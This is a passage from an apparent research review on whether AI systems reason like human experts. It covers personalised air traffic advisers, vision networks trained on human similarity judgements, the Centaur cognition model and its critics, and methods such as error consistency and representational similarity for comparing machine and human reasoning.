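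In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe two earlier systems of this general kind. Regtuit and colleagues built one that reproduced controllers' "best practices", and Tran and colleagues built one that learned from controllers' solutions during training. Both approximated controllers as a group. Guleria and colleagues criticised earlier work on learning from demonstrations because it used only three conflict angles and let the controller turn only one aircraft, which the researchers had chosen in advance. The two controllers in Guleria and colleagues' own study clearly differed in which aircraft they chose to turn.

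Westin and colleagues wanted a model of each controller. They had 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden each solve six conflicts six times. For this part they used supervised learning, which imitates recorded answers, as Maia does. A network took in a picture of the controller's display and chose among 16 possible answers, each covering a small range of headings. There was too little data to train the individual models reliably, so the researchers built them from consistent patterns in each person's solutions, a return to something like building models by hand. Only the group models had enough data, with 720 solutions for the Italian one and 1,296 for the Swedish one, which also used the Italian data.

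The researchers did use reinforcement learning for a third model, which was meant to be optimal and did not take the controllers' solutions into account. It adjusted the settings of a standard avoidance algorithm, mainly the target separation between aircraft and how far ahead to act. The target separation was 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles in Italy, depending on the conflict, and about 10.5 in Sweden, where the researchers had given the model different options. The "optimal" solution therefore depended partly on the designers' choices, as it would in any system whose reward people have to define.

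Guleria and colleagues had many more solutions per person, and they also used supervised learning. Their model predicts the parts of a manoeuvre one after another, adding each prediction to the inputs for the next. It identified which aircraft the controller would turn in 95.1% of cases for one controller and 93.7% for the other. Always guessing the aircraft each controller turned more often, the nearer or the farther, would have been right about 71% of the time for the first controller and 57% for the second. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the published input features include the distance from the conflict point to where the manoeuvre started. An advisory system in actual use would not have that distance before the controller acted.

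### Matching people's sense of what is similar

The argument from frames in *Autonomous Horizons* concerns how a system interprets a situation before it makes a decision. Researchers in computer vision have tried to train this interpretation more directly, using a psychological test called the odd-one-out task. A person sees three pictures, such as a dog, a fish and a fern, and picks the one that doesn't belong. Picking the fern means that the dog and the fish seem the most alike to that person.

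A vision network can take the same test. It represents each image as a list of numbers, and a simple calculation on two lists (their dot product) gives the similarity of the two images. The network's odd one out is the image outside the most similar pair. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger networks were better at classifying photographs but not consistently closer to human judgements of similarity. A simple mathematical adjustment, trained on people's answers, brought the networks substantially closer to those judgements.

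Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, developed that adjustment into a method for retraining whole networks. They started with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. They took the representation x that an existing network, the "teacher", gave each picture and changed it to

x′ = Wx + b

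where training chooses W and b. If S(i, j) is the similarity of pictures i and j after this change, then the probability that the teacher pairs them and rejects picture k is

P(i, j) = e^S(i, j) / (e^S(i, j) + e^S(i, k) + e^S(j, k))

Training brings these probabilities close to the estimated split in people's answers, so the teacher also learns which cases people find uncertain. A penalty limits how much W disrupts what the network already represents well.

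Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher model to answer 10 million new odd-one-out questions about photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They sorted the photographs into 500 clusters and built each question from two photographs in one cluster and one in another. Finally, they trained a range of other vision networks to reproduce the teacher's answers. This turned a limited set of human judgements into a much larger training set, although any error in the teacher would pass to the other networks.

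They tested the result on new human judgements at three levels:

| Type of judgement | Agreement before | Agreement after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were between broad categories, where the worst network had been little better than guessing. The retrained networks could exceed the agreement among people because Muttenthaler and colleagues scored them against the majority's answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority. One network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background, but after retraining it placed them close to other animals.

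After the training, the networks' uncertainty also correlated more strongly with people's response times. For broad categories, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. The training improved ordinary performance too. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons when the networks had to learn a new category from a single example, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

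This kind of likeness is closer to a shared frame than the likeness in the chess or air traffic work, because the training changes how the network relates things to one another. The likeness does not extend to how the network uses those relations to reach a decision. The judgements also came from people looking at everyday objects, and someone proficient in a field may see different similarities there. A network trained on the physics undergraduates' judgements would have learned to group springs with springs. An air force that wanted a system to relate radar tracks as its best analysts do would have to collect those analysts' judgements.

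Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context and possible differences between individuals and cultures, and that copying every human judgement may be undesirable. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses the lack of context by showing an extra image as context when asking which image is the odd one out. Context can make things similar even when they look nothing alike, such as a traffic jam and a closed bridge for someone trying to reach work.

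### Centaur and the dispute about it

Each of the models so far covers one kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover human choice in general. They converted 160 psychological experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks, into text. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then one participant's session, choice by choice.

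They used it to fine-tune (train further) Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They added new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained only those, so that the model would assign higher probabilities to the participants' choices. Its predictions of the instruction text did not count towards the training score. The resulting model, Centaur, takes in a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, and outputs probabilities for the next choice.

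Binz and colleagues tested it on participants whose data they had held back. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to what people did.

| Model | Average score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' models for the particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |

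The last column is e raised to minus the score. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option gambling task.

Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what this means. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers made two objections in a *Science* news report, which Kritik Bakis reposted as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. One is that Centaur behaves in ways no person could. It recalled up to 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. The digit recall is better evidence, because limited memory shapes much of human reasoning and a language model that can access its whole input has no such limit. The reaction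 times matter less, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on choices and estimated response times indirectly, from the uncertainty of its predictions.

Bowers also objects that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as when two clocks agree on the time although one has gears and the other a circuit. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that the same function can rest on different mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur models behaviour without specifying any mechanisms of thought, so it could in principle fit data unrelated to cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes Psych-101 as a resource but finds no theory in the model.

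Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on understanding the task at all. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the input in three ways:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks.
- With an instruction to always answer "J" in place of the real one, it again beat them on all four, when a model that obeyed would have chosen J every time.
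- With nothing left except the participant's earlier choices, it beat them on two.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. The last test supports this best, because the input no longer contained any problem to solve. The false instruction is weaker evidence, because the participant in the transcript had plainly not been pressing J every time, so a good predictor of that participant would have had reason to ignore the instruction. Centaur also did worse in every altered condition than with the full text, so it did use the rest of the input.

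Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on three kinds of task, feeding its own answers back in so that it could not rely on a real person's earlier choices. In one gambling task it scored 54.12 on average, against 52.78 for people, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In another task, its simulated sessions showed the same mixture of strategies as the human population. This is evidence that Centaur does more than copy the last few answers, but the tests compare results, and two different processes could produce the same distribution of results.

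Centaur's internal representations predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. This shows that the representations contain information related to brain activity, but not that Centaur uses that information as a brain does.

Binz and colleagues partly agree with the critics about the lack of a theory. They describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, and give an example of how it might help. Participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Another language model produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not. In these cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised, human-readable rule that combines both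 considerations fitted the data about as well as Centaur did.

For a designer trying to meet the tenet, this may be the more promising use of a model like Centaur. The designer uses the trained model to find where a hand-written account of expert reasoning is incomplete, improves the account, and builds the system from it. The account would still need testing against how experts think, because it too came from fitting their choices.

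### Whether human text is enough

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might come to reason like people without this extra training. Some results support this. Llama, with no training on Psych-101, predicted people's choices nearly as well on average as the models psychologists had built for the purpose. GPT-3.5 matched more human chess moves than Maia-2, although it had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves. *UniMaia* (2026) notes that GPT-3.5 plays chess well only with an appropriate prompt, so getting it to match human moves still took some effort.

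*MAME*, a study of human and machine vision, discusses the hypothesis that networks with different training data and aims are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. If people's minds approach it too, systems would come to resemble people without being trained to. But the study found that people and networks agreed only on the higher-level features of images and differed in the early stages of processing.

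Other results are less encouraging. Binz and colleagues report that many language models lack the deliberate exploration that Centaur shared with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that two of Google's Gemini models, which handle both text and images, matched people's similarity judgments much less closely than the retrained vision networks did. These language models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily closer to people. Developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning to produce correct answers, which rewards any method that works, humanlike or not.

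Human text is also an imperfect record of proficient reasoning, because its writers range from beginners to experts and mostly write down their conclusions. Physicians who had stopped thinking about the steps behind a rule would presumably also leave those steps out of their writing.

To find out whether a language model is congruent without further effort, a researcher would have to test it before any fine-tuning, on problems too new to be in its training data, and compare its answers with those of people proficient at such problems. The researcher would need to compare how often the model agrees with these experts with how often they agree with each other. The researcher would also need to check whether the model fails on the same cases as the experts, and whether changes that alter their decisions, such as a shorter deadline or a missing fact, alter the model's in the same way. These tests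 would still give only indirect evidence of how the model reaches its decisions. A stronger test would be to find the part of the model that represents an intermediate conclusion, such as "the infection is bacterial", change it, and see whether the final decision shifts as a physician's would.

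## Measuring how closely a system's reasoning matches a person's

A system can match a person in the answers it gives, the errors it makes, the way it represents a problem or the steps it takes to solve it. It can have any one of these matches without the next. The usual explanation is a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982, which describes anything that processes information at three levels:

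- The computational level is what the system works out, and why.
- The algorithmic level is the representations it uses and the procedures it applies to them.
- The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as neurons or silicon.

Two systems can produce the same output by different methods, as the sorting programs quicksort and mergesort show. Quicksort picks an item, separates the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and then sorts each group the same way. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both produce the same ordered list, so an evaluator who saw only the outputs could not tell them apart. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this pair to argue that similar output is necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

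The tenet mostly requires a match at Marr's algorithmic level, because congruence concerns representations and processes, which are almost exactly what he placed at that level. Answers and errors give only indirect evidence about that level, but they are much easier to collect.

### Answers and errors

The chess and Centaur scores measured agreement on answers, which is hard to interpret when both parties are good at the task, because two systems that are usually right will usually agree, whatever their methods. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask whether two decision makers make mistakes on the same cases more often than their accuracies alone would predict. They call this error consistency and measure it with Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic social scientists use for agreement between raters.

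If one party is right with probability p1 and the other with probability p2, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong in this share of cases:

expected agreement = p1 · p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Kappa is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a human is right 90% of the time and a machine 85%, and in 88% of cases they are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, so κ = (0.88 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.45. An agreement of 88% sounds high, but 78% would have come from accuracy alone. Over 200 cases, the figures work out like this:

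| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 163 | 17 |
| **Human wrong** | 7 | 13 |

If the errors had been unrelated, about 3 would have coincided, but 13 did. The highest possible κ in this example was 0.77, because even if the machine had shared all 20 of the human's errors, it would still have made 10 of its own.

Kappa has three limitations for testing autonomous systems. It records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it treats a physician who mistakes meningitis for flu and a program that mistakes it for a stroke as agreeing. It also requires a correct answer to score against, which many planning problems lack. For example, an air traffic controller who turns a different aircraft than the system would hasn't made a mistake. Finally, kappa is unreliable when errors are rare. If a planner and a system are each right 98% of the time, each will make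 about four errors in 200 cases, and kappa will depend on whether one or two of those errors happen to fall on the same cases.

κ may also be high only because some cases are hard for everyone. Most methods of recognising a dog will fail on a blurred photograph. A low κ is somewhat better evidence that the methods differ, and Geirhos and colleagues treat a κ of zero as proof that they do. That seems too strong when the errors are lapses of attention, since two people using the same method would lapse at different moments. The safest way to interpret a machine's κ is to compare it with the κ between two people.

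Geirhos and colleagues compared how people and 16 standard vision networks recognize objects in the same images. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. In the largest experiment, with 1,280 images and ten people, each image combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
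| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was designed to resemble the part of the primate brain that recognises objects, and it led a benchmark that scores networks partly on how well they predict the firing of neurons. Yet it made the same kinds of errors as an ordinary network. These networks are old, and a larger 2021 study, also co-written by Geirhos, found that networks trained on far more images often made more humanlike errors, although a substantial gap remained. The CORnet-S result remains a warning about method, because a network designed and scored for likeness to the brain did no better than an ordinary one on a measure it was not optimised for.

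### Representations

A system's internal representations are hard to compare directly with a person's because the two can differ in length, and lists of different lengths cannot be correlated. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025), which compares people and vision-language models on questions about driving scenes in Peru, gives the example of a network layer with more than 1,000 values per image and a brain recording from 80 neurons.

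Representational similarity analysis compares how a system and a person each relate a set of items to one another. The evaluator shows both the same items and calculates, for every pair of items, how similar the system's two responses are, then does the same for the person. The two resulting tables are the same size regardless of how many neurons each has, so the evaluator can correlate them. The person's responses can come from brain scans or from answers to questions.

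Here is an invented case with three road scenes, in which 1 means that a party treats two scenes as identical:

| Pair of scenes | Commuter | System |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam and closed bridge | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Traffic jam and open road | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Closed bridge and open road | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The commuter groups the scenes by whether they mean a late arrival. The system groups them by whether there are cars in the picture. The correlation between the columns is about −0.5, so the two parties relate these scenes in nearly opposite ways. (Three pairs are far too few for a real test. A hundred scenes would give 4,950.)

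This measure comes closer to the shared frame that Zacharias and colleagues wanted than any score based on answers, but it can mislead in several ways. Similar items can inflate the score, because almost any network will represent two nearly identical photographs similarly. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that two untrained networks with random weights scored at least as similar as a trained network and a further-trained copy. Correcting for the similarity of the inputs lowered the random pair's score to 0.43, well below that of the trained pair. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetries in the chosen items as another source of error.

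A more basic difficulty is that the same behaviour can rest on different representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this mathematically for simple linear networks. Many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, and as the weights drift among those settings, the similarity score between two networks fluctuates unpredictably. The score tracks function reliably only when some constraint forces a single arrangement of the representations. Even then, two different constraints can give imperfect similarity between networks that compute the same function.

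*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) finds a related problem in small networks trained to report two features of their input. The networks' similarity scores depended heavily on how difficult the features were, not only on which tasks the networks shared. An evaluator could therefore find a strong match on a prominent feature, such as the number of cars in view, and miss a disagreement about the feature that determines the route.

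Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models on human similarity judgements. After such training, a high score shows mainly that the training worked. A system may also represent something without using it, so an evaluator has to look at the steps in its reasoning as well.

### The rule behind the answer

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) checks the rules that people and language models say they used to solve puzzles, as well as their answers. The 480 puzzles come from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which is built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

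The researchers tested three reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering): OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They classified each stated rule as intended if it used the concept the designers had in mind, unintended if it fit the examples but used something else, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the change was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant wrote roughly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour value, and remove the first two. The models received the grids as digits, with each colour assigned an arbitrary digit, and Gemini had found a pattern in the numbering that happened to fit the examples.

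The table gives the results when the models worked from digits and could run Python code. The last three columns break down only the correct answers.

| | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| People | 73% | 91% | 4% | 5% |

More than a quarter of o3's correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with about 9% for people, although o3 appears to match people when judged on answers alone. The human figures come from an earlier study that collected rules only for correct answers, and they exclude the 19% of rules that were too unclear to classify.

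The obvious objection is that the people saw coloured pictures while the models received digits. A person given a page of digits might also notice that the removed shapes had low numbers. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are questioning the inference from high scores to humanlike abstraction, which others had drawn from the same digits. That reply is fair for their purpose, but the objection matters more to an evaluator of congruence because it leaves open whether the difference lies in the reasoning or in the input. The Defense Science Board had a similar worry about machines with different sensors.

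The models also tried the puzzles as pictures, and their accuracy fell sharply. With Python, o3 got 29% right, while Gemini and Claude each got less than 7%. But o3 stated the intended rule on 40% of the puzzles, Gemini on 24% and Claude on 14%. They often had the right idea but misread the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. Comparing only their answers would have made the models look less humanlike than their rules did. o3 still took shortcuts with pictures, as 19% of its correct answers came with an unintended rule.

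These results depend on the stated rule being the one the model used. Beger and colleagues found that the rule fitted the grid the model had produced in more than 92% of cases, but that check cannot establish whether written reasoning is faithful. When they ran a subset of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases. Running each case once would therefore give a fair estimate of the overall rate but an unreliable verdict on any particular decision.

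Beger and colleagues did not repeat the classification with later models, but they did give OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 two sets of similar puzzles, from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, with arbitrary symbols in place of the digits. Its accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on the first set and from about 23% to 15% on the second. The change should not have affected a solver that reasoned about objects, so the model probably still got some help from the numbering or from its familiarity with the usual format.

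### The structure of the reasoning

A stated rule compresses reasoning into one sentence. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared whole records of reasoning. They listed 28 elements from cognitive science, including working forwards from the facts, checking a step and noticing the limits of one's own knowledge. They then used another language model, GPT-4.1, to mark where each element appeared in about 192,000 records from 18 models.

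To compare language models with people, the researchers wrote 30 problems that needed no special expertise. People recruited online thought aloud as they solved them, producing 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen language models solved the same problems once each. Every element in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' records. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' records, perhaps partly because people don't say practised steps aloud.

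People and models differed mainly in how they monitored and directed their own reasoning. Some cognitive scientists place this kind of control between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, because it concerns which procedure to use when time and effort are limited. People mentioned their goals and their own limits more on problems with no clear method or answer than on well-defined ones, while models mentioned them less. Models also checked their work much less on the problems with no clear method or answer, while people checked theirs at about the same rate on both kinds.

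Incoherent reasoning was also a weaker sign of error in the models than in people. Li and colleagues scored logical coherence from 0 to 2. Correct human transcripts averaged 1.81 and incorrect ones 1.02, so a listener could often hear that a person's reasoning was failing. In the models' records, the difference was only 0.18. An operator who listens for confusion would get little warning of errors from these models.

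The order of the elements also differed. In the wider collection, the models most often started working towards a solution at once, but in their successful records they tended to pick out the relevant features of the problem first. This resembles the contrast between the physics students and the doctoral students, who looked past the springs and ramps before choosing a method. When the researchers gave models instructions based on the successful pattern, the five strongest gained 9.7 percentage points on the less well-defined problems, while the weakest lost accuracy overall.

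For the tenet's purposes, the human data are the weakest part of this comparison. Judging by the averages that Li and colleagues report, people solved only about 40% of the problems and the models about 80%, so a machine that reasoned just like these participants would not be reasoning like a proficient human. The judge may also have favoured the models, because for problems without a definite answer it compared each response with one that a language model had written. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial system, so the results may not hold for the models a designer would use now.

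### The time it takes

How long people take to solve a problem is also evidence of how they reason. A reasoning model's nearest equivalent is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the two across four domains of reasoning, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. The length of the chain of thought predicted people's response times both within a task, where harder items took people more time and the model more tokens, and between tasks.

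Part of the match between a model's token counts and people's response times could come from reading, since longer questions take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inference to the best explanation, found a correlation of 0.67 between an item's length and people's response times. The match remained highly significant for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, after the study controlled for length. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that turning a model's reasoning effort up or down did not change how well its token counts matched human times.

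The finding therefore looks sound, but it is weak evidence that the system and the person reason through the same steps. Quicksort and Mergesort both take longer on longer lists, even though they sort them differently. Critics published similar objections, including one whose title refers to "no deep insights" into reasoning processes. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match was worth explaining, and that the length of a chain of thought can track how much thinking a problem takes even if the chain is not faithful. This reply defends the finding but gives up most of its value for evaluating congruence.

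*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) distinguishes recognizing that a problem is hard from deciding how much thought to give it, a difference that a match in timing can hide. People tended to disengage from hard problems, while the models kept working on them. An operator who expects such a system to stop and ask for help, as a colleague might, would misjudge it.

Some newer experiments separate the stages of a decision. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares people and a broad range of language models with a near-optimal strategy on a task that separates collecting evidence from drawing a conclusion. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions. This separation would be useful for a surveillance drone, because a commander may care whether the drone looks where an analyst would look, even if it combines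 the evidence quite differently.

### Choosing a test

A contractor's claim that a system "reasons like an expert" is too vague to test. The evaluator should first get the contractor to restate it as a claim about one kind of match, and then choose the test and the standard of comparison to fit. For a system that plans missions, the options would be roughly these:

| Claim | Test | Standard of comparison |
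|---|---|---|
| It makes the choices that expert planners make | Share of identical choices on new cases | How often the planners agree with one another and with themselves |
| It goes wrong where they do | Error consistency | κ between pairs of planners |
| It relates situations as they do | Representational similarity | A second planner, and an untrained network |
| It solves the problem by the same steps | Stated rules, plus cases on which rival rules give different answers | Rules drawn from the planners' own think-aloud protocols |

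The comparison should use proficient people, so most published results can't serve as evidence about a particular system. An evaluator of a joint team may prefer low agreement (κ) between the planner and the system, because a planner who makes the same error as the system can't catch it.

Only the last row tests the process that the tenet describes, and there the constructed cases deserve more weight than the stated rules. Suppose an air traffic adviser recommends turning one aircraft behind the other and gives the geometry of the crossing as its reason. Its advice agrees with the controllers' on recorded traffic, but it might be turning whichever aircraft comes second in the data because that was the right choice in most of its training examples. To check, the evaluator can swap the order of the two aircraft in the data and change nothing else. A controller would still give the same instruction.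 If the adviser now turns the other aircraft, the claim that it reasons like a controller has failed, however sensible its stated reason. If its advice stays the same, the evaluator has ruled out that shortcut but still has to test for others.

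## Testing whether operators accept a system that reasons as they do

Zacharias and colleagues argued for congruence by predicting that operators would trust a system more if it approached problems as a person would. Testing this means separating trust, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, from acceptance and correct reliance. Acceptance is whether the operator takes the system's advice. Correct reliance means taking the advice when it is right and refusing it when it is wrong. Operators can accept advice from a system they distrust if they have no time to think of anything better, and they can trust a system that is about to cause an accident.

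### Replaying controllers' own solutions

The closest test comes from MUFASA, the European project that logged air traffic controllers' commands and replayed them as a machine's advice. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives a full account of the experiment. Earlier projects had tried to build software that solved conflicts in a controller's style but could not guarantee a match. The MUFASA researchers avoided this problem by using no conflict-solving software.

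Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand. The researchers spent two weeks turning these solutions into scripted advice. The controllers then worked through the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's solution to the same conflict, which also worked but turned a different aircraft or used a different manoeuvre.

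The researchers disguised the replays with the same rotated maps and renamed exit points as in the preliminary trial. They also surrounded the two conflicting aircraft with other traffic and displayed a running score to keep the controllers busy. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

Each controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice. In half of the conditions, the system would carry out the advice if the controller didn't respond in time. This made no detectable difference, probably because the controllers seldom let the time run out.

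| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average agreement (0 is the overall average, 1 is one standard deviation above it) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, which is good evidence that operators more readily accept solutions like their own. But the colleague's solution also came from a trained human, so both kinds of advice arguably satisfied the tenet as Zacharias and colleagues worded it. Controllers still rejected the colleague's solution 43% of the time. Matching the individual operator raised acceptance, but such a match is more than the tenet requires and harder for a designer to provide.

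The quality of the solutions may also have affected the results. Westin acknowledges that some solutions to each conflict were arguably better than others, for example because they involved a shorter detour. If most controllers found the better solution, a contrasting one from a colleague would more often be worse. The researchers could have controlled for this by having controllers exchange solutions in pairs, so that every solution appeared once as a controller's own and once as a colleague's, but they did not.

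Busy traffic raised acceptance about as much as likeness did, from 57.0% in light traffic to 74.6% in heavy. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice, in which case some of the acceptance reflected haste rather than trust. The experiment also could not show whether controllers relied on the advice correctly, because all of it worked, so accepting everything was safe, and the researchers had told them it would work.

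The adviser in the MUFASA experiment displayed recordings, so it matched the controllers' solutions without doing any reasoning, although a 2014 journal paper on the experiment was titled "Will controllers accept a machine that thinks like they think?" Westin distinguishes conformance of "product" (the solution) from conformance of "process" (the reasoning behind it), and concedes that researchers mostly have to infer the process from behaviour. MUFASA therefore tested only part of the tenet, because it showed how operators respond to familiar solutions but not how they would respond to a system that reaches its solutions by familiar steps.

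### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The most surprising result was how often controllers disagreed with replays of their own decisions. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project, reports 61 disagreements in 256 replays, or 23.8%. Westin reports 64, exactly a quarter, which fits the other totals in his thesis.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations with 14 Swedish controllers. Controllers might change their preferences from one run to the next, they might resist advice because of where it came from, or the display might not have shown them why the advice made sense.

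The best supported explanation is that the controllers were inconsistent. The analysis of their habits showed that they repeated the broad pattern of a solution more reliably than the exact commands. A controller who turns the first aircraft one week and the second two weeks later will sometimes mistake their old solution for someone else's. The researchers may also have misjudged what counted as a controller's own solution. Some of the original replays were averages of several solutions, so a controller could have rejected a solution they had never used in exactly that form.

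To test for bias against the source, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The group accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so it would have been hard to detect any effect of the label or of how closely the advice matched their own thinking. In a questionnaire, two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance was a poor measure of what they thought.

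The label did seem to affect the controllers' opinions. They rated the solutions labelled as human as safer (by 6.6%) and more like their own (by 19%), even though the two sets were identical. How similar an operator finds a solution may therefore depend partly on who they think is giving the advice. But the researchers lost some of the data and had usable ratings from only four people, so this is only weak evidence.

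The other nine controllers, all trainees, compared two displays. One showed which headings were safe at an aircraft's current speed, and the other showed the safe headings for its whole range of speeds at once. The trainees found the second display more cluttered, but said it made the reasons for a solution easier to understand. The choice of display didn't change how often they accepted the advice. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions that were their own and 12 of 18 that were their colleagues'. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) reported in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* that this difference was not significant.

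The researchers nonetheless proposed introducing new automation by having it first solve problems the operator's way, then move towards better solutions as the operator came to trust it. This addresses the problem that people may not trust a system until they have used it, and may not use it until they trust it. But it relies on familiarity to gain trust before the system's performance justifies that trust, which Westin considers an ethical issue for designers. Operators who came to trust the system while it copied their methods would also need to know when it stopped doing so.

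### MAHALO: matching the controller or explaining the machine

MUFASA included no advice from a machine that solved conflicts in its own way, but a successor project, MAHALO, did. Its researchers asked whether machine learning for controllers should match their strategies, be transparent to them, or both. *High-level questions*, a page on MAHALO's website, defines the match as "external, overt, and observable", so this project also tested the similarity of solutions rather than of reasoning.

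Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, set out the four possible combinations:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlike the controller** | "Stupid AI" does something strange, and the controller doesn't understand why | "Peculiar AI" does something strange, but the controller understands why |
| **Like the controller** | "Confusing AI" does the right thing, but the controller doesn't understand why | "Perfect AI" does the right thing, and the controller understands why |

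The labels count whatever the controller would have done as "the right thing". That is reasonable when the choice is a matter of taste, but not when the controller would have made a mistake.

The experiment itself had three levels of each factor. The advice came from a personal model of each controller, a model of the group, or an "optimal" model that ignored the controllers' solutions. The explanation also came in three forms:

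- a line showing the advised heading
- the line and a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds
- the line, the diagram and a short text that included the separation the system was aiming for

The controllers returned four to six weeks after the researchers had recorded their solutions. They supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and suggested a new heading when it found a conflict. Each controller faced all nine combinations in two conflicts, one with the aircraft's paths at 68 degrees to each other and one at 134 degrees. They could accept the heading, adjust it, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice and turn the other aircraft. The simulation then paused while each controller rated the advice.

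Westin and colleagues excluded two of the 34 controllers because of faulty data. They analysed the remaining 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden separately because the models and the controls differed between the countries.

| Conflict | Advice the controllers agreed with more | Advice they rated as more like their own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimal | Optimal |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | No significant difference |
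| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimal | Personal and optimal |
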